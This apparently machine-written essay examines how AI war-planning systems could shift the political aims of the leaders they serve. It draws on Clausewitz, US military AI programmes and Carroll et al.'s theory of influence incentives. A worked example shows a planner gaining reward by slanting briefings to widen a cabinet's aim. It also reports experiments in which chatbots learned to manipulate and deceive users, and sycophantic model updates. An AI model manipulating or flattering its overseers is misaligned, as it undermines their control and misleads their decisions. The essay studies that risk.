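# How AI war planners could change the political aims they are meant to serve

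## War aims and the work of a strategic planner

The political aim of a war, or war aim, is the result a government wants the war to bring about, such as recovering lost territory, removing a hostile regime or simply surviving. Armed forces serve this aim by pursuing military objectives, things that force can accomplish directly, such as destroying an army or taking a port. To connect the objectives to the aim, strategic planners judge how the war is going, design campaigns and forecast where each one would lead. They report to the political and military leaders who decide.

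An AI strategic planner is an AI system that does this work. No government has publicly described one that does all of it, but the United States military now uses AI for several parts. Leaders set the aims that planners serve, but they choose those aims partly based on what planners tell them. An AI planner could therefore change the aim it serves, whether or not its plans are good. This can happen even where the law is clear about who may revise the aim, because the person with that authority still relies on reports, options and forecasts prepared elsewhere.

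### The aim governs the campaign, and the campaign acts back

In *Determining Political Objectives*, Vego (2025), who teaches at the US Naval War College, describes a political aim (he says "political objective") as one that would, if achieved, secure important national or alliance interests in part of a theatre of war. Politicians are responsible for setting the aim, and military leaders for preparing, planning and conducting operations. Vego thinks politicians should also consult military leaders when choosing the aim.

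Military planners need to know the political aim before they can propose a course of action. When China intervened in the Korean War in late 1950, President Truman gave General MacArthur no clear political aim, and MacArthur and the Joint Chiefs of Staff protested that they could not offer a course of action without one. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Defense Secretary Cheney asked General Colin Powell for military options, and Powell insisted on hearing the political aims before he would develop any.

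The classic statement of this view is *On War*, by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), who held that war is a continuation of politics. In the passages that Vego quotes, the political aim determines both the military objective and how much effort a state should make to achieve it. The value of the aim determines how much the state should sacrifice and for how long. Once the effort exceeds the value of the aim, the state must give up the aim and make peace.

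A government can apply that last rule only by comparing, month after month, what the aim is worth with the campaign's losses and spending so far and those that seem likely to follow, so the course of the campaign can change the aim. Roger Clark (2025) builds his argument in *Military Strategy and the Political Dynamics of War* on this influence. He contrasts a "sequential" view of war, in which politicians fix the aim and then hand the fighting over to soldiers, with a "simultaneous" view, in which political and military events keep altering each other. He traces the sequential view to Clausewitz's contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini and to the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He reads Clausewitz as supporting the simultaneous view, but grants that others read Clausewitz differently.

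Roger Clark draws his cases from recent wars. In Iraq, the American government first wanted a stable democracy and later settled for a country that was stable enough for American troops to leave and not controlled by Iran or jihadi groups. In Ukraine, battlefield results led Western governments to send money and weapons, which changed what Ukraine could attempt next. Clark chose these cases to illustrate his argument, so they do not test it. Still, it is hard to dispute the modest version of his claim, that leaders revise their aims in light of how the fighting goes.

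### One planning cycle

A hypothetical war helps show how political aims and military plans affect each other. Suppose a neighbouring state has seized a coastal province. The president's guidance, which states the aim and its limits, is to recover the whole province within a year and keep the war from spreading.

The staff then assesses diplomatic, economic, social and ethnic conditions as well as the two armies, in what Vego calls the strategic estimate. Much of the estimate concerns the enemy's intentions, which nobody knows for certain, so it has to rest partly on assumptions. Such assumptions have gone badly wrong, as when the German leadership in 1941 grossly underestimated how many weapons the Soviet Union could produce and Russian intelligence in 2022 misjudged how hard Ukrainians would resist.

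The staff uses the assessment to develop courses of action, each a complete plan. In the invented war there are three: assault the province, blockade its port, or hold the present line while diplomats talk. These form the option menu. The staff attaches a projection to each, which is a forecast of its results, costs, duration and chances. The assault has a 60 percent chance of recovering everything within ten months, with 20,000 dead. The blockade would take two years and kill far fewer people, but its odds are worse. Holding the line would keep what the army already has and gain little more.

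The president decides on the assault. Four months later the army holds the port and the coast road, and 12,000 soldiers are dead. According to a new assessment, taking the rest of the province will require two more years. The president issues revised guidance to keep the port and the road and negotiate over the remainder, so the next planning cycle starts from a different aim.

Planners influenced the president in this story through their assessment of how the war stood, the options they offered, and their projections. The president never saw the front, and the estimate of two more years came from the staff. If the staff had estimated eight months, the president might well have kept the original aim, and that choice would have been reasonable. The options matter in a similar way because a leader can hardly choose a plan that no one has proposed, a familiar complaint from the White House's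 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan.

Influence of this sort is part of a staff's ordinary work. Even in Vego's orderly procedure for setting aims, planners make the strategic estimate first and draw the candidate aims from it. Pressure can also run from leader to staff. Vego writes that before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies came under heavy political pressure to accept information from an Iraqi opposition of doubtful credibility, and that policymakers then treated possibilities as facts. The leaders' wishes helped to shape the reports that were later used to justify what they wanted.

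### How an AI system gets its aim

Engineers mostly train modern AI systems rather than write out their behaviour line by line. Three terms from machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data or trial and error, are enough to understand how this training works.

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation, such as which plan it produces from given guidance and reports. It is unrelated to government policy. A reward function is a rule that scores each action or result with a number. During training, the system tries many actions, often in a simulation, and an algorithm uses their scores to adjust the system's internal settings so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The designers' intentions affect the outcome only through the score. If the score counts square kilometres recovered, training will favour a policy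 that recovers territory, even if the president no longer wants it.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and much of the military software described below, first learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing. Developers then train them further with rewards, often based on people's ratings of their answers. When such a model drafts a campaign plan, it usually receives the war aim as written instructions, not as a term in its reward function. Amar Marathe, who manages an experimental Army planning tool called COA-GPT, considers communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, an official military news item published by DVIDS in July 2026.

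Someone has to decide which political aim the planner should pursue, whether that aim is written into its reward function or its instructions, and in a long war both of the obvious choices fail.

If the designers bind the planner to the aim the president stated in the first month, and the president later settles for the port and the road, the planner still ranks plans by whether they recover the whole province. Offensives therefore stay at the top of its list. By Clausewitz's rule, the president was right to drop the larger aim once it required more effort than it was worth, but the planner's rankings now push the government back towards it.

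If the planner instead follows whatever the president currently wants, it avoids the first fault. But what the president wants in month five depends partly on the assessment, options and projections the planner produced in month four. A gloomy projection could lead the president to accept a small, easily achieved aim, and the planner would then score well for achieving it. The score alone cannot show whether the planner served the president's aim well or shifted it to something easier. Formal work on AI incentives shows when a system trained to maximise such a score stands to gain by shifting the aim.

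A natural compromise is to let the aim change only when the president formally issues new guidance. This stops the planner from guessing whether the president has changed their mind, but it does little to limit the planner's influence on that change, since the new guidance still relies on its reports. The dilemma is theoretical, and nobody has reported it from an AI planner in a real war.

### AI planning systems in late 2026

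The AI systems in use or under test today support military staffs by summarising, drafting, comparing and recommending. No AI system sets a war aim in any of the accounts below. Almost all the public information concerns the United States, and it comes from officials defending a programme, companies with software to sell, and journalists who often rely on unnamed sources.

Thunderforge comes closest to the planning cycle described above. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced it in March 2025, with Scale AI leading the work and Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The unit's requirements, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), call for software that can summarise large volumes of information, draft operations plans and orders, run automated wargames of different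 courses of action, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. The unit expected the first deployments, at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, to support campaign development and strategic assessment. In the invented war, the staff's work reaches the leader through the assessment, the option menu and the projections, and Thunderforge would contribute to all three.

It is less clear how far the project has got. Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in the 2025 round of Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). The command did test some of the software in a tabletop exercise that June, when the project was still at an early stage, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. The test version used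 several AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks in sequence with little prompting, to criticise war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners had missed. Scale AI promises that the tools will be "always under human oversight", with staff officers reviewing the drafts, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). The company's sales claim that planning is 36 percent faster comes from a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which cites results from the two commands.

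Agent Network is newer and broader in scope. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, listed it among seven priority AI projects, as decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). The department officially launched it on 25 June. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". They add that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Officials also told MeriTalk, a trade publication, that it would recommend courses of action, starting with military decision-making and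 predictive targeting.

These are descriptions of a launch, and there is little evidence of performance. The War on the Rocks commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* notes that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the priority projects and had not commented on their status. Existing rules on autonomous weapons mostly do not cover software that only advises.

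GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a general platform that gives military personnel access to commercial AI models. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that it had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 agents. He singled out its use for searching federal law and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. By the end of August, Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, put the number of users at 1.5 million. Staff officers can presumably use it for planning documents, but these figures don't measure how often they do.

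The fullest evidence from an actual war comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Stanley credited two data systems, Maven Smart System and War Data Platform, with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets. Maven, built by Palantir, merges intelligence and operational data on one screen. Stanley said it has over 50,000 users, from forward-deployed operators to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the President. If that is accurate, the President already receives a picture of the war that AI helped to assemble, and he is the person who sets its aims.

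Press accounts differ somewhat on what the AI models did in this campaign. War on the Rocks states that Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a source familiar with Claude's military uses said the model mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and humans still ran the targeting. Former officials told CBS News that AI can also help the military wargame scenarios, though the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the tools. Both accounts of Claude's role concern targets and intelligence, well below the level of war aims.

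The most recent report, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, November 2026), draws on an interview with the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands. *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, The Vanguard USA's summary of that interview, reports that engineers sitting with the operations staff built about 33 tools in the first two weeks of the war, and that about half remain in use. One tool summarised State Department cables about access, basing and overflight rights. Another gave the commander an account of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, which the official said used to take four or five people hours. All the numbers come from that one official, and no one has checked them independently. The second tool does a small version of the assessment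 step, because the commander now reads a machine's summary of the day instead of his staff's.

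## How a planner can gain by changing the aim it serves

A planner that follows its leaders' current wishes can score well by serving those wishes or changing them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when changing what people want scores higher. Their examples involve recommender systems, chatbots and personal assistants. Applying the theory to a war cabinet rests on argument rather than experiment.

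### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe the task of a trained AI system as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, a transition function that gives the chance of each next state after each action, and one reward function that scores every step. The system must find the policy with the highest expected total score over H steps, where H is the planning horizon.

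Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption of a single reward function. In their Dynamic Reward MDP, the way people score outcomes can change, partly because of what the system does.

| Part | Meaning | In a war cabinet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State (s) | The situation outside people's heads | The front line, losses, stocks, diplomacy |
| Cognitive state (θ, theta) | Whatever affects how people judge results | The cabinet's aim, fears and beliefs about the enemy |
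| Action (a) | What the system does at one step | This month's campaign proposal and the briefing that goes with it |
| Transition function (T) | The chances of each next state and next cognitive state, taken together | Where the front and the cabinet's aim may stand next month |
| Reward functions (R with subscript θ) | One scoring rule for each cognitive state | How a cabinet with a given aim rates the month |

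The transition function has to cover the world and the people together because a single action can change both. For example, one action can include an order for the army to advance and a briefing that justifies the order to ministers.

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so cabinets in different cognitive states can score the same month of war differently. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best by every reward function that people could come to hold. In such a problem, no policy can be called best until someone decides whose scores count.

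Carroll and colleagues argue that a planner's designer still has to choose which of the cabinet's aims counts, even if a single reward function treats the aim as one more fact about the world, like the weather. If the function scores each month by the aim held in that month, the designer has already made that choice. If the function doesn't specify which aim to use for each month, the designer still has to choose.

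The model describes one person, but a cabinet has several members. Carroll and colleagues think the model could easily be adapted to a group, with the changing reward functions representing the group's combined preferences, but they leave that work to others. A cabinet's combined preferences can also change without anyone changing their mind, for example when a sceptical minister resigns.

A bigger complication for war planning is that cognitive states include beliefs. If ministers rate an advance more highly after learning that the enemy is short of shells, their aim may not have changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should not generally count as a change of reward function. However, the methods used to learn reward functions from people's ratings cannot reliably separate beliefs from wants, so a planner trained on those ratings would treat a change in either as a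 change in what earns a good score.

### Influence, measured against doing nothing

To say that a planner influenced a cabinet, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the system with an "inaction policy", which does nothing at every step. Under any policy, people's cognitive states follow some path over time, and each possible path has a probability. A policy π influences people if it changes those probabilities:

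$$P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here π_noop is the inaction policy, the do-nothing baseline. Changing the odds is enough. If a cabinet had a 10 percent chance of widening its aims without the planner and has a 30 percent chance with it, the planner has influenced the cabinet, even if the aims happen to stay the same. (What "doing nothing" would mean for a planner built into a working staff is a hard question in its own right.)

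An objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is best under that objective influences people's aims. If even one of the best policies left those aims alone, designers could choose it without doing worse under the objective.

Neither definition distinguishes good influence from bad. A planner that correctly warns a complacent cabinet of an invasion influences it as much as one that invents the invasion. Carroll and colleagues give two mathematically identical examples. In one, a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, a digital trainer nudges a tired woman off the sofa, and she is glad afterwards. Most people would object to the first and many would welcome the second, so the scores alone cannot show which influence is acceptable.

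### A slanted briefing over twelve months

The simplest way to make a planner follow its leaders is to let the cabinet of each month judge that month. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The formula scores what happens at each step t (the state, the action and the next state) using the reward function of people's cognitive state at that step, then adds up the scores. This seems fair because people judge each moment as they live through it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time already use something close to it. The formula also describes a planner that follows whatever the president currently wants.

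In a hypothetical example, a cabinet is fighting only to retake a border town. Each month the planner can run a limited campaign for the town, with an honest briefing, or a wider campaign against the enemy's capital, with a slanted briefing that exaggerates both the threat and the chance of a quick victory. The slanted briefing permanently commits the cabinet to toppling the enemy government, starting the next month. The cabinet rates each month as follows.

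| The cabinet's aim that month | Limited campaign | Wider campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited: retake the town | 6 | −5 |
| Wider: topple the government | 1 | 10 |

Over twelve months, an honest planner earns 12 × 6 = 72 points. One that slants its briefing from the start earns −5 in the first month, when the cabinet still wants only the town, and 10 in each of the next eleven, for a total of 105. A planner trained to maximise the year's real-time reward would therefore learn to slant its briefing from the first month, because each month of delay would lose it four points. Starting as late as month nine would still earn more than staying honest, by 73 points to 72.

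Twelve months of the wider campaign are worth −60 by the cabinet's original aim. By the wider aim, they are worth 120, and the honest year would have been worth only 12. The problem is normatively ambiguous because each aim favours a different campaign. The monthly ratings would show one bad month followed by eleven good ones, and the ministers would have given the high ratings sincerely.

The totals for shorter horizons show when slanting starts to pay.

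| Months counted | Honest briefing | Slanted briefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | −5 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 25 |
| 12 | 72 | 105 |

In the first month, the planner scores 11 points less by slanting than it would by being honest. It scores 4 points more in each later month, so three later months make up the loss.

The example assumes that the change of aim is permanent, but the planner's incentive does not depend on this. If the cabinet returned to its original aim after three months with the wider one, the planner could slant its briefing again, and each four-month round would earn it 25 rather than 24. The example also leaves out the vote. A cabinet that rates the wider campaign at −5 would presumably refuse it, so in practice the briefing would have to change ministers' minds before they decided.

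One can also object that if the original cabinet truly opposed a march on the capital, perhaps it should have rated that month −60 rather than −5, and slanting would no longer give the planner a higher total score over a year. Carroll and colleagues answer a similar objection to their example about Bob. If the earlier self may raise its score to block the change, the later self may raise its score to secure it, and the two could go on raising their scores forever. They add that real-time reward assumes that scores from different times can be added up and that a 10 from one state of mind means the same as a 10 from another, and that both assumptions are disputed.

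The second assumption can produce odd results. In another of their examples, a person in an ordinary state of mind scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction by five points in both states, yet real-time reward favours influence at every step but the last, because the influenced person scores everything higher. A frightened cabinet that is grateful for any plan would raise a planner's score in the same way.

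### When influence is certain to pay

The cabinet example is a special case of a general result, which Carroll and colleagues label Theorem 1. It covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, no chance events and just two cognitive states. People begin in θ₀. A particular action, available in some state that the system can reach, moves them to θ₁, and they never go back. In a lightly simplified notation, the condition is:

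$$\bar{r}(\pi, s_1, \theta_1) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

Here r̄ is the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. The first term is the average that some policy π earns starting from s₁, the state that follows the influence. The second is the best average that any policy in Π₀, the set of policies that never influence anyone, can earn. If the first term exceeds the second by more than some positive number ε, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that are best under real-time reward will influence people.

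In words, if people would give higher scores on average after the change than they ever would without it, a planner that looks far enough ahead will bring the change about. The proof uses the same arithmetic as the repaid loss. Reaching the new state of mind lowers the total score once, by a limited amount, while the gain grows with every step and eventually exceeds that loss. For the cabinet, the average scores are 10 after the change and 6 without it, a gap of 4, and "far enough ahead" means four months.

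The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a planner may also gain from influencing the aim in other cases. Real-time reward favours whichever aim earns the highest scores, for good reasons or bad, so the theorem does not predict that planners will be warlike. If a cabinet bent on conquest gave its planner 2 points a month, and one that had settled for a ceasefire gave it 8, the same reasoning would favour gloomy briefings that persuaded ministers to accept a ceasefire.

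### How far ahead the planner counts

Carroll and colleagues find that the planning horizon affects influence in three ways, and not all of them give designers a reason to keep it short.

A planner trained on longer episodes can learn more kinds of influence. If it takes five monthly reports to convince ministers that the enemy is about to collapse, a planner trained on three-month episodes can never complete the series during training, so training cannot reward it for doing so.

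A longer horizon also gives influence more time to repay its cost, as it did from the fourth month in the cabinet example.

The third effect works the other way, because a short horizon can hide the later harm from influence. The paper's example is clickbait, which wins a click today but loses the site its readers' trust later. A war planner could do much the same with flattering reports. Suppose the cabinet scores an honest monthly report 6 and a flattering one 8, but after a flattering report it stops trusting the planner and scores every later report 3. A planner that counts only one month would flatter. A planner that counts two months would report honestly, because two honest reports total 12, while a flattering report and the distrusted one after it total 11. YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait.

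All three effects can appear in one problem. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and possible but not worthwhile from two steps to five. It is the best policy from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen onwards. A designer who shortened the horizon from twenty steps to ten, hoping to make the system safer, would create an incentive for influence. Changing the horizon can also replace one kind of influence with another, since a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may plan far enough ahead to gain from making people addicted.

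In this theory, a planner's horizon is how far ahead it counts its own rewards. This can be shorter than the months or years a strategic planner has to forecast. For example, a planner could project a two-year campaign but be scored only on this month's report.

A planner may also end up with a longer horizon than its designers chose. Carroll and colleagues describe recommender systems that pick one video at a time but rank the candidates by their predicted effect on the whole viewing session. If engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it approaches the policy that a long-horizon system would have learned. A planner that drafted one report at a time could drift in the same way if engineers regularly retrained it to predict ministers' satisfaction at the end of the war.

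### Where the influence comes from

Even if an AI planner's briefings change a cabinet's aim, the planner's gain may not be the reason. The same slanted briefing can come from an incentive learned in training, an unplanned side effect or an inherited bias, and each needs a different fix.

A planner has a trained incentive to change the leaders' views when changing them is what raises its score. We can test for this on paper by holding the aim fixed. If the cabinet always wanted only the border town, the slanted year would earn −60 instead of 105, and the planner would gain nothing by slanting.

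A planner can also change leaders' aims as an unplanned side effect that does not raise its score. Suppose engineers train a planner only to save fuel and ammunition. It keeps proposing a blockade of the enemy's port, and after half a year ministers talk as though the war had always been about the port. Ordinary psychology could explain the shift. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how preferences form and reports that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and that past investment makes them persist with failing courses of action. The planner's score would be the same whether or not the ministers changed their minds.

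Carroll and colleagues deliberately count such cases as influence incentives, provided that every best policy has the effect. Their example is a system rewarded only for acting at random, whose random actions happen to change people. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier used a narrower definition, under which an incentive exists only if the system could change its score by controlling people's evaluations directly. The broader definition fits war planning better, because a government that has drifted into a larger war has the same problem whether or not the planner's score rose.

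A planner's inherited leanings come from outside the war its leaders are fighting. A language model may pick them up from the histories, doctrine and news it was trained on, and experimenters have measured leanings of this kind. They can also come from the organisation that pays for the planner. An air force that commissions the system and supplies its own staff's plans as examples will probably get a planner that favours air campaigns. Improving the reward function for the cabinet's satisfaction would not remove these leanings, because they do not come from that reward.

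The direction of the slant can help show where it comes from. A trained incentive should favour whichever aim earns high scores from the leaders the planner serves, so it could push one cabinet towards escalation and another towards an early peace, whereas an inherited leaning should push both the same way.

### Experiments in which training produced influence

The experiments concern simulated users and chatbots, not war planners. The earliest, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), showed that an incentive to influence can have no effect under one training method and a strong effect under another, even with the same reward. The paper calls an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it.

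One of their tests is a small game in which a program chooses at each step to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next one. The researchers trained the program on the current step's reward only, so it should always have defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did. Then they added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many copies of the program learn side by side and the worst-performing fifth are periodically replaced with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for a higher reward at the next step. In a forecasting test, programs similarly learned to make a deliberately bad guess about one quantity because it made another easier to predict.

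Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the cooperation game in three of five runs even without an outer loop, so an outer loop was not the only cause of failure.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing simulated users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner. Their users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. Because the drift was built into the simulation, the experiment shows that the training method can increase it, not that real readers behave this way. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that a system may look safe only because it is weak. A countermeasure that moved each program between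 copies of the environment worked well in the small tests but failed with the recommender.

Like the simulated audience, a cabinet can change because its ministers are persuaded or because they leave. Governments could also create an outer loop without meaning to. A defence ministry that tried twenty versions of a planner, dropped those its leaders rated worst and copied those they rated best would be running population-based training by hand, even if each version had learned only to forecast the next month accurately.

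Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues extended the tests to language models in their 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, in settings modelled on everyday use such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to win approval. When only 2 percent of users could be manipulated, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly, so an average over all users would have hidden the problem. Extra safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

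This is the closest laboratory evidence for the trained incentive, but it does not show the behavior in the cabinet example. The users were simulated, and the chatbots won approval within conversations rather than by changing what someone wanted over months.

A milder version of the problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The episode shows that training on approval can distort a widely used model's advice, but it doesn't show that the model changed anyone's aims, since flattery mostly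 confirms what people already think.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of people who compared pairs of short routes through a simple driving game. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's ratings.) The researchers changed which route people said they preferred by displaying calculated scores, by training people to judge in a certain way, and in some settings just by rewording the question. They meant to change only how people expressed their goals, not the goals themselves. The study shows that approval scores depend on how they are collected, but because the researchers did the steering, it is not evidence that models learn to influence people. A planner that designed the page on which ministers compare campaigns could raise its ratings without changing the ministers'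 aims.

Kanwal and Tran draw a broader conclusion from the psychology. They argue that if interacting with AI systems helps to form people's preferences, designers have to manage how those preferences develop as well as satisfy current ones. Their proposal is theoretical and is not backed by a training experiment.

### Are real planners trained on leaders' approval?

One objection is that none of this describes the planners that armed forces use. Public descriptions of Thunderforge and Agent Network cover drafting, wargaming and recommending, but not training on leaders' ratings. War cabinets are small, wars are rare, and ministers do not score each month from −5 to 10. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers the related possibility that developers trained older battle-management systems on simulated commanders' behaviour to learn which information commanders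 find important. She thinks this unlikely for most systems, because it would have taken enormous amounts of clean, standardised data that probably do not exist.

The objection is largely right about the twelve-month incentive. No one has reported a planner that learned over the course of a war to shift its leaders' aims to get a better score, and the data to train one would be hard to collect. The objection is weaker against influence that needs no such training.

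Developers usually train the language models inside newer planning tools on people's ratings before any armed force buys them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this training can teach a model to persuade its raters by any means that works, including flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. Whether these habits carry over to campaign briefings is an open question, but a model could show them in the cabinet room even if no one there rates its answers.

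Approval can also affect which tools survive after delivery, because staffs keep the ones they like. US Transportation Command, for example, kept about half of the apps that engineers had built for it during the Iran war. There are good reasons to drop a bad tool, and nothing suggests that those apps misled anyone. But if officers kept planning tools mainly because leaders liked the briefings, they would be selecting for pleasing briefings, regardless of what the developers had trained the tools to do.

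Instructions can have a similar effect within a single task. Davidovic describes agents built on language models that make a plan, act, check the result, and repeat these steps if they have not reached the goal. Suppose a staff officer tells such an agent to revise a campaign plan until the minister approves it. The agent would look for a briefing that wins approval, with no further training. It might succeed by making the threat assessment more alarming.

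Davidovic's main worry is that AI agents interpret what a commander meant. Given a broad goal, an agent breaks it into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change. She makes this case about sensor data and battle management, not strategy, and acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Applied to a war, though, the same process could change the aim without any leader deciding to change it. The cabinet would still say it wanted the border town, while the planner's list of smaller goals had grown to include the railway behind it and the airfield that protects the railway. The cabinet would probably learn of the change from the next set of reports, which the same planner might well have written.

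## How reports and projections of the war can move a leader's aims

A cabinet learns how its war is going mostly from reports. An AI planner that summarizes those reports can change what ministers want without inventing facts, even if it has no incentive to mislead. Its projections can have the same effect. Nobody has measured either effect in an AI planner used in a war, so the evidence comes from human staffs, official claims about the 2026 war with Iran, and tests in which language models summarized news, medical notes and product reviews.

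### Turning 3,000 reports into two pages

In the earlier hypothetical, a president wants to regain a coastal province. In the fourth month of the war, units at the front send 3,000 reports, which the AI planner condenses into a two-page assessment. This requires choosing what to measure, which date to compare against, how large an event must be to include, what to put first, and how to express uncertainty. An officer may make some of these choices in the planner's instructions, and the model makes the rest.

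The measure of progress used in a report can change what a leader aims for. For example, an army might have retaken only 35 percent of a province's land, but have 70 percent of the inhabitants behind its lines because that land includes the port city and the towns along the coast road. A president who sees only the population figure could reasonably settle for the port and the road, while the land figure makes stopping there look like leaving two-thirds of the job undone.

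The date a report uses for comparison can also move a leader's aims. Suppose the enemy fired 1,000 shells a day in the first week of the war, 160 a day last month and 200 a day this month. Shelling is down 80 percent since the war began but up 25 percent since last month. The first figure suggests the enemy is near collapse, which favours pressing on, while the second suggests it is recovering.

An AI planner that leaves small incidents out of its reports can hide heavy losses. If it reports only events that killed ten or more soldiers, it will include a failed assault that killed 40 but omit 300 ambushes on the coast road that killed two each, or 600 in total. A president who never hears of the ambushes will think the road is safe, and will find it easier to make holding it the new aim.

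The president probably won't notice the gap, because machine-written reports can look complete when they are not. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 machine-written reports on five disasters with 121 reports by humanitarian organisations. On coverage of 15 expected topics, the best machine reports on one cyclone scored about as well as the human ones. But across the three main disasters, the machine reports reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0 percent of the official figures published the same day, mainly because the models worked from social media posts that contained few of those figures. The study has a single author, who relied largely on other models as judges. Still, a war staff could plausibly fail in a similar way if a unit stopped reporting and the assessment still covered every expected topic.

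Model-written summaries can also favour whatever comes first in the source text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found this bias in about 10 percent of summaries. The models were small or old by current standards. If newer models have the same bias, the order in which staff load field reports would affect what the president reads.

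Readers too give more weight to what comes first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary and customer reviews of the same products in varying order, and whatever people saw first anchored their judgement. Reviews read second could still shift an opinion formed from the AI summary, but a summary read second could not shift an opinion formed from reviews. People also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. A president who read the field reports after the assessment might therefore correct a slanted first impression, but few presidents have time to read them.

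In a larger experiment, described in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) gave 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health questions. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position. Putting the summary at the top of the page strengthened the effect on attitudes but made no clear difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

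The laboratory evidence on how models reword uncertainty applies most directly to military reporting, because many people handle a report on its way up. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to rephrase scientific findings and sentences from X-ray reports without changing their meaning. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise a statement's certainty than to lower it. The effect could grow with repeated rewriting. Claude 4.5 (H) raised the certainty of 20 percent of the medical sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem. The researchers used another model to judge certainty, after checking its judgments against those of 129 people, who often disagreed among themselves.

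Suppose a battalion officer writes that the enemy "may be running short of shells". If models at brigade, division, corps, theatre and capital each rewrite the report, the "may be" could drop out, and the president could read that the enemy is running short. That would make an offensive look more attractive, though nobody had learned anything new.

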